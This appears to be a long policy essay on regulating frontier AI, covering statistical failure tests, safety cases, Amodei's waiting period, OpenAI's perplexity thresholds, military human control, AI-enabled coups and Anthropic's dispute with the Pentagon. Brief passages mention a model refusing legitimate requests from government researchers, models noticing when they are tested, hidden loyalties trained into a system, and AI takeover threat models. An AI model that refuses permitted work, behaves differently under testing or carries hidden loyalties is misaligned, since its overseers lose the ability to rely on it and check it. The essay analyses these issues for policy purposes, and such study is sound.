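When failures are common enough to count, a regulator can set an exact limit. Levy and Perl complain that the main AI laws and frameworks require acceptable risk without giving a number. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Under their proposal, a statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate. The tester needs no access to the model's internals.

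The simplest test of this kind counts failures. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, its chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure is 5 per cent. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other small rates, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

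| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A good system can easily fail such a test. One that fails once in 10,000 uses has only a 74 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. If the regulator instead allows one failure in 4,742 trials, the same system has a 92 per cent chance of passing, and a pass is equally strong evidence.

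A bad system is more likely to pass if its developer is free to try again. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the regulator has to count every attempt.

The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question would not be. They must resemble real use too. Suppose the testers left out a kind of request that makes up a tenth of real use, and the system fails on 2 per cent of those requests. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2 in 1,000, however well it did in the test. Even small differences between the test and real use can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes to the requests' form.

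Deliberate misuse is harder still, because an attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail instead of sampling at random. Levy and Perl's method covers only a system's own errors, and they don't claim that it measures attacks.

Trials alone cannot practically show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Aviation standards require a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Showing that through trials would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Aviation also relies on tracing software through every stage of its design, which engineers cannot yet do for a large neural network.

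### Safety cases

A rule can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot design a weapon, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff could stop it in time. A reviewer then looks for the weakest step. The reviewer judges the argument, which may be good even if the system is dangerous in a way nobody has considered.

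In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence, so it can leave out awkward results, and a reviewer who depends on the developer for money or access may not press hard. Safety cases can keep up with new knowledge because the developer writes a new one for each system and can use the latest tests. In Kaplow's terms they are standards, so each one requires new expert judgement.

That judgement may also get harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that methods for checking whether a model has the aims its makers intended will get worse, and that models will become more aware of when people are testing them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on how to probe safety cases for flaws before first using such models.

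### Elapsed time

A waiting period starts when a developer finishes a system and ends on a fixed date. It doesn't depend on any measurement of the system, so nobody has to agree on a test, and a model that underperforms in tests is delayed as long as any other.

A fixed wait slows research more when progress is faster. Suppose a developer's research speed depends on its best available model and doubles every T days, and researchers must wait w days before using each improved model. When the rule takes effect, research runs at 2^(−w/T) of the speed it would otherwise have.

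| Research speed doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 97% | 89% | 84% |
| 120 days | 92% | 71% | 59% |
| 30 days | 72% | 25% | 13% |

The effect then weakens somewhat, because slower research lengthens the time between doublings. The figures also depend on the rule covering every improvement. If it covers only large ones, a developer can make many small ones instead. The developer can also delay declaring a model finished while continuing to use it, or describe research on new capabilities as safety work.

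### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on companies at the frontier of AI. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise all five:

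- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
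- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research may continue. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model.

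*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much the waits would slow progress. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks later | about 2 months later, with a 60 to 90 day wait |
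| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later, with a 60 to 90 day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later, with a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the longer wait, Lifland also makes the generous assumption that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks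 even if they simply added up.

Lifland still thinks the trial is worthwhile, partly as practice. It may also show how much researchers can learn about a model in two weeks, which nobody can learn from a forecast. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders cannot see whether it complies. Evaluators inside the company might be able to check, if their access is as broad as Amodei proposes. But according to Diario TI, Amodei presents the trial and the company's other voluntary steps, such as postponing the training of its next model, as experiments that Anthropic has not promised to continue.

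### OpenAI's rising thresholds

OpenAI's plan to hold developers at successive capability thresholds would rely mainly on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November for shared limits based on that measure.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that it has not trained on. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

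L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N and perplexity = e^L.

Developers usually report L, which they call log-perplexity or loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token is 37 per cent at 0.99, 40 per cent at 0.91 and 45 per cent at 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The possibility of untested abilities is the best argument for a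 general measure, since a capability test can find only what its designers look for.

Mint's *Explained* quotes four limitations of perplexity that Pachocki conceded. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some of the text is unpredictable.

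Perplexity scores are very hard to compare because the differences are so small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 apart, and a different choice of test text could shift a score by that much. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. The blogger thezvi (2026) makes the same objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but thinks each company's own trend is still worth publishing.

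Perplexity's most damaging limitation for a rule is that it leaves out later training. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's data, the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have let most of that progress through. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve but stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

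Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how quickly a cap on perplexity would become outdated. Among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best models did (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into other methods.

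The unknown floor on perplexity also complicates later limits, because Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. Evenly spaced limits would then allow ever bigger jumps in ability between checks.

Amodei's wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything by then, unless an agency extends it. OpenAI's limit would stay in place until developers showed that they had met a milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The limit could therefore prevent a dangerous step, or last for years if nobody met the milestone. Amodei's wait is much closer to ready because its length is specified, whereas Pachocki gave no first limit or date. However, Amodei gave no values for his own capability thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges that applying shared standards will inevitably need some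 judgement, and proposes that limits on AI should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

### Revising a rule without emptying it

If thresholds can rise, someone can raise them whenever they become inconvenient. A fixed rule will go out of date, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule that the developer can change at will. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its own safety policy in February 2026.

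An expiry date forces people to review a rule. But if the whole rule lapses after two years, a company that dislikes it only has to block its renewal. Drafters can avoid this by letting only the threshold expire and specifying a stricter one that takes effect if nobody agrees on a new figure. Companies then have a reason to help update the rule.

Drafters could require a company to announce any change to its rule a year before the change takes effect. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that loosened its rule for a model it had just finished would therefore probably lose its lead before the change took effect, so it would gain little. Notice would be harmful if the rule turned out to be too weak, so drafters could let stricter changes take effect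 immediately. The drawback is that a rule that was too strict by mistake would also stay in force for a year after the company announced the change.

A rule can let someone other than the developer revise it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold as technology develops, and Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period. An outside reviser has less to gain from weakening the rule, though companies can still lobby it. It also needs enough expertise to notice when a measure has stopped working.

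Drafters can also fix the procedure and leave the technical content open. A rule might require an evaluator chosen by the regulator to test every new model with the best methods available at the time and publish the results. The developer would then have to wait 30 days before using the model in its own research. Because the rule would name no benchmark, it would still work when METR's tasks became too easy. But companies would find it harder to predict what they had to do, and evaluators might settle for tests that every model passed. To prevent weak testing, the rule could keep the old test in force until the evaluator had shown publicly that the new one caught every model that the old one did.

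## What may the system be used for, and who may decide?

Safety tests can show that an AI system does what its owner wants, but not that other people can accept what the owner wants. A government might use a perfectly obedient system to watch its citizens or fight wars without soldiers. So a deployment rule also has to settle what people may use the system for and who may decide.

### When a rival is about to deploy

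A state faces what a forum essay calls the rival AI deployment problem when it is more than 75 per cent sure that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears that the rival will use it against the state's interests or values. This problem concerns what everyone else can do before the rival deploys, whereas Karnofsky's deployment problem concerns a developer deciding whether to use its own system.

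The essay assumes that one very capable system arrives suddenly, that states control its development, that their rivals feel threatened, and that the rivals know how close the system is. Its author thinks a gradual arrival is more plausible, but assumes a sudden one because it makes the conflict easier to see. The last assumption, about what rivals know, is shaky. The Soviet Union built a nuclear weapon sooner than the United States expected, and Western intelligence missed the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s. A state could hide an AI project among data centres that run many other systems.

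The author also defines deployment unusually broadly, to include starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI and acting on the advice of a system that never leaves its closed environment. Rivals who accepted this definition would need to reach an agreement before training began.

The threatened state can accept what is coming, try to reach an agreement, or threaten force. Small countries may have no choice but to accept. Great powers have sometimes done so too: the Soviet Union dissolved without a major war, and the United States did not attack it in the 1940s to stop it from getting the bomb. But the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 ended in war.

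Coercion could mean sanctions, sabotage or air strikes. By the time the essay appeared, Iran's nuclear programme had faced sanctions, Israeli threats to bomb it, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of its centrifuges. These measures delayed the programme without ending it, so Iran's opponents were tempted to go further. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

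The author concludes that an agreement before deployment may be the least bad response, but says little about why the leading state would sign one. A commenter suggests that it would sign for fear that rivals might band together to attack it while they still could. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, a leader with a 99 per cent chance of winning would refuse any share below 98. If its rivals also had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the prize by attacking first, its minimum share would fall to 100 × (0.99 × 0.8)², or about 63. A threat could therefore produce a fairer agreement, but it could also start a war, and a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide its project and finish sooner.

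### The short reflection

One of the proposed agreement's two main clauses forbids deployment until the system is "provably aligned", meaning its makers can prove it has the aims they intended. Almost every state could accept that in principle, because almost nobody wants a system that escapes its makers' control. But nobody can currently prove that a large neural network has the intended aims, so the clause is a ban of unknown length unless it is read loosely, in which case whoever judges the evidence decides when the system may be deployed.

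The other clause sets out what the system may be used for. Most states would probably accept medical research, work on clean energy or the production of animated films, and would reject a system that promoted a narrow ideology. Many uses are harder to classify. Research in fundamental physics could lead to new energy sources or new weapons. Even preventing global catastrophes could alarm other states if it meant watching their laboratories or interfering with their armed forces. A state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Drafters may need to forbid specific results in such fields, such as weapon designs, because forbidding the whole subject would also block too much useful work.

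The author calls this negotiation the short reflection, after the long reflection proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. In a long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future it wanted before doing anything irreversible. The short reflection would come between developing AGI and deploying it, and would settle only enough for rival states to tolerate the first uses of AGI. The long reflection would follow deployment.

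A hasty agreement could settle too much. If the Romans had been able to fix their morals permanently, slavery might still be legal everywhere. That is a reason for the short reflection to focus on forbidding irreversible steps, but this still involves some moral choices. People who care most about preventing extreme suffering object that if every option stays open, somebody may choose torture, so they would want at least some prohibitions to be permanent.

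The proposal's timing is a weakness. If states negotiate only after one of them has AGI, they will no longer be behind a veil of ignorance, because they will know who has the advantage. They could do most of the negotiating earlier, since they don't need a finished system to decide whether it may command an army.

### Human control of military action

The United States and China may have begun to answer that question. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

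Bessent also said the two sides agreed that neither should launch a "major military operation" without involving a person. That version is much weaker, because if a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, a person has launched the operation without any person deciding whom to kill.

The leaders did not include the understanding in any written statement after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's more general wish to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The evidence for a military agreement is therefore mostly one American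 official's description of a private conversation. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Even a written version would need a definition of "involved". An officer who has to approve 1,000 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A useful rule would specify which decisions need a person, what that person must be shown, and how much time they must have to decide.

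A rule covering every military decision would go too far. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because sailors could not react in time. Armies also fear losing to an enemy that doesn't wait for its officers to decide, and Liao says that China's military wants AI partly to act faster than its adversaries. The easiest place to begin is with irreversible decisions that would take people only a few extra minutes. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but clearer commitment than Bessent's.

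### Bars on using AI to seize power

Human control doesn't help if the person in control is the danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize a state. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the systems best at planning, persuasion or hacking.

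They recommend that developers bar their systems from helping with coups, include that ban in contracts with governments, and check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and not let any one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

A rule on suppliers or command is fairly easy to check, because it concerns contracts and how an army is organised. A rule that the system must refuse to help with a coup depends on the system recognising one. After a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and a system that obeys the wrong side has helped with a coup. Drafters could avoid leaving this judgement to the system by requiring approval from two branches of government before anyone uses military AI inside the country.

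Limits that bind the state work only if the state also accepts them. The US government has already punished one AI company for insisting on limits much narrower than these.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to enforce these limits, because it could not see the department's requests to Claude or shut down a model the department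 was running.

In autumn 2025, the department demanded a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He called its concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin later observed that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national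 security rather than a threat to it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

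Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She found that the statute in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a deployed model. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

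On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that the statute behind it did not require hostile intent, and that it was enough that the department could reasonably fear Claude refusing to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice. The majority also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which is inconsistent with Judge Lin's findings according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

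The judges drew different conclusions from similar facts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one judge in the majority calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at oral argument. Judge Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal of researchers' requests at a government agency. According to Judge Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

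On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department of War told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

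Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the limits no longer affect what the American military does. Hours after the break, the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI. As in the race model, a developer that holds back alone may be replaced. The dispute did bring the two limits to public attention, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that, after the appeals ruling, the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

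The government's better argument is about planning. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that follows when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, a defence official, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, the waiver was badly designed, because an army in combat would have depended on a phone call to a private company with no agreed criteria for the answer. Deciding on the exceptions beforehand would have met much of the objection.

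"All lawful uses" is a good limit only where the law is good, and the law on AI surveillance may be badly out of date. But whether to allow such surveillance is a political question that a legislature has a better claim to settle than a company does. The limit on autonomous weapons is different because it depended on how reliable Claude was. Anthropic knew a lot about that, and independent tests could show when the limit was no longer needed.

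### Four possible deciders

Each possible decider has some advantage the others lack. They also differ in how prone they are to capture, which happens when a body comes to serve an interest it is supposed to check.

| Decider | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Speed | Likely source of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Best on the system, poorer on its uses | Weak | Hours or days | Investors and large customers |
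| A national government | Depends on what developers disclose | Strong at home, weak abroad | Days for an order, often years for a law | Officials who want to use the system |
| Several states together | Each may hide its own projects | Covers more people, but often leaves out weaker states | Usually years | The leading states |
| The public | Little at first, better after study | Strongest | Months or years | Whoever frames the question and picks the experts |

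A developer knows how its model fails, but may know little about what a customer does with it. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's work with Claude. A developer can refuse a use faster than anyone else, and this ability is worth protecting because its refusal may be the only early warning anyone gets. Its permission is worth much less, because voters did not choose the developer and it profits from saying yes.

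**A national government.** Trump announced his ban on Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, and some agencies began cutting off Claude that same day. An executive can therefore stop a use quickly, but it can also make mistakes quickly, and Judge Lin's ruling against the ban came six months later. A legislature is slower, but it includes the opposition and is not usually the body that wants to use the system. The same ministry should not both apply for a military use and approve it.

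**Several states.** States can jointly decide on uses that affect people beyond any one country's borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states jointly halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. It argues that a halt is the only acceptable response to the danger of AI taking over, but expects the proposal to appeal also to states that worry more about unemployment or geopolitical instability. The forum essay describes two ways for states to cooperate. They could run a joint project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that every member could see inside, or each could keep its own project and let the others inspect it. A joint project is easier to trust, but whoever took it over would face no rival.

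**The public.** A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair began discussing abortion law in November 2016, and the country voted in May 2018 to change its constitution. If AI systems' time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months. An assembly is therefore too slow to assess a particular model, but it is a good way to settle years ahead whether AI may judge criminal trials or command troops.

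Chance also affects small assemblies. If 55 per cent of a country favours some use, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people has about a 13 per cent chance of containing a majority against it. If the assembly needs 67 votes to approve the use, the chance of approval is about 1 per cent if 55 per cent of the country agrees and about 97 per cent if 75 per cent does. A high threshold therefore suits decisions that would be hard to reverse.

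A rule can also require a second, independent approval. As with votes among developers, this makes it less likely that an unsafe system is deployed and more likely that a safe one is held back. A second approval helps with questions of fact, but another safety expert doesn't help answer whether a government should monitor everyone's messages. Voters or their representatives have to decide that.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

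In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people eventually signed it. The statement defines neither condition and gives nobody the job of declaring that they have been met.

Because the ban covers development, scientists would have to agree about a system before anyone had built it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a capable system exists, so the ban might prevent researchers from getting the evidence needed to lift it. Supporters of the ban can reply that nobody should build a system if they can't tell beforehand whether it will be controllable.

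To measure scientific consensus, someone must first decide who counts as a scientist. Company researchers know the systems best but often own shares in the companies. Academics have less at stake but also less access to the systems. Pollsters could publish the two groups' answers separately and require agreement from both.

The response rate matters too. If 300 of 1,000 scientists answer a survey and 80 per cent of them think superintelligence would be safe, that is 240 people. Depending on what the other 700 think, the share of all 1,000 who agree could be anywhere from 24 to 94 per cent.

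Counting how many scientists consider a system safe also hides how worried the others are. Suppose 90 per cent consider it safe and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, while the other 10 per cent put it at 20 per cent. The average estimate is about 2.1 per cent, which is far too high for a disaster that could kill everyone. Surveys should therefore ask for probabilities and reasons. Lifting the ban could require that nine in ten scientists in each group put the risk below an agreed level in two surveys a year apart, and that independent reviewers judge the answer to the minority's main objection to be sound. The numbers would be arbitrary, but everyone would know them in advance.

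Polls can measure public support, but the results are hard to interpret. People will answer differently if the question describes a machine that might cure cancer than if it describes one that some scientists think could kill everyone. They may also change their minds after a week of hearing evidence. A citizens' assembly followed by a vote would test considered opinion better than a single poll.

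It is also unclear whose support should count. Superintelligence would affect people everywhere, so a vote in the United States alone would not be enough. A simple world majority would give great weight to India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people, while one vote per country would give Iceland as much say as India. The Council of the European Union combines both methods for many of its decisions, requiring the support of 55 per cent of member states that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A global vote could use a similar rule, but many governments would not let their citizens campaign or vote freely, so a poll in those countries may mainly record what people think it is safe to say.

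### The view that those in charge must act

Some researchers who expect AGI to be extremely dangerous think all this leaves out the most likely situation, in which the first capable system arrives when others are about to build uncontrolled ones. They would welcome a competent worldwide effort to manage AI, but they don't see one, and they think committees have a poor record. They expect that whoever happens to be in charge will have to act, and that a small group may have to use its system for a drastic step that stops everyone else from causing a catastrophe.

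They accept that such a group has no right to choose humanity's future. It should remove the immediate danger without imposing its own values, and hand the larger decisions back to a process in which people's morals can keep developing. They think a group careful enough to control AGI is also likely to be careful about power.

That last claim is doubtful. A group's skill at controlling a machine is not evidence that it would willingly give up control of a country, and the group would be judging its own fitness. Preventing every other laboratory from building AGI would also take enormous power, so the plan would depend mostly on the group's promise to hand that power back. Rivals who heard of the plan would have a strong motive to attack first. Critics add that nobody yet knows whether worldwide cooperation is infeasible, since states have barely tried it.

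A rule can still provide for emergencies. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends troops into hostilities without authorisation to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. A deployment rule could similarly allow a short list of defensive uses to begin immediately, such as repairing software that an attacker is exploiting. Each use would end after a few weeks unless a legislature renewed it. Such limits may be contested, though, as presidents have often disputed that the resolution binds them.

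### The danger of a power to halt AI

A regulator that can stop dangerous systems can also stop its opponents' systems. It might block a company because its owner supports another party, or demand favours in return for approval. If it halted everyone except the army and one trusted company, it could create the concentration of power that limits on use are meant to prevent.

Judge Lin's findings strengthen this objection. In her view, the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, using only its power as a customer. A regulator able to forbid training or release, as Amodei proposes, could do a company far more damage. The appeals court disagreed about the motive, but its ruling is hardly more reassuring. It read unclear parts of the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and a regulator could cite national security too in most cases involving advanced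 AI.

Several limits would make such a power safer. The regulator could be allowed to delay a system but never to order its use. It could act only on grounds it had adopted and published beforehand, and its decisions could be appealed quickly to a court that did not have to accept its claims about security. Most importantly, a halt would also apply to the government's own systems. These limits would not restrain a government willing to ignore its courts, and people who expect that from their government have good reason to prefer weaker regulators, even if that makes AI somewhat less safe.

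### Trump's rejection of global rules

Trump opposes any such international powers. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. The same week, Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their technological lead.

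This position has serious arguments in its favor. A world regulator would answer to no electorate, and a government that joined could not easily leave if the regulator made bad decisions. Democracies might obey the rules while other states cheated. The benefits of AI would come later for everyone, including people who are already ill.

But if each country decides alone, the rest of the world has no say in uses that could harm it, and each government still has a reason to hurry, because it fears the others. Many Americans also disagree with Trump about rules at home. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

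Trump's position allows agreements between individual governments, and according to Bessent, Trump made one with Xi in that same city. Such agreements involve no international regulator, so each government would have to judge for itself whether the other was keeping its word.

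## How have AI developers' own rules fared?

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish rules for itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, but give their own views rather than the centre's.

By 2026, companies had built some of the models they had written these frameworks for, so their actions can be compared with their promises. If a company acts against its commercial interest because an earlier rule required it, that is evidence that rules set in advance can work, whereas the same step decided on by managers at the time is evidence only that they were cautious then.

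### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model had certain dangerous abilities, the company had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

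Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It publicly promised not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Williams and Freund trace an exception in a footnote through the versions of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

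Anthropic had expected some of the later requirements, such as preventing misuse by hostile states, to be difficult or impossible to meet alone. It hoped that by then the danger would be obvious and governments would help, so its promise to pause depended on a political forecast.

Anthropic's policy was still closer to a complete rule than OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival. It specified a trigger, an action and a waiver, but no consequence for breaking it. Anthropic also ran the tests, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards, so an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken the rule.

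### The first use of stricter safeguards

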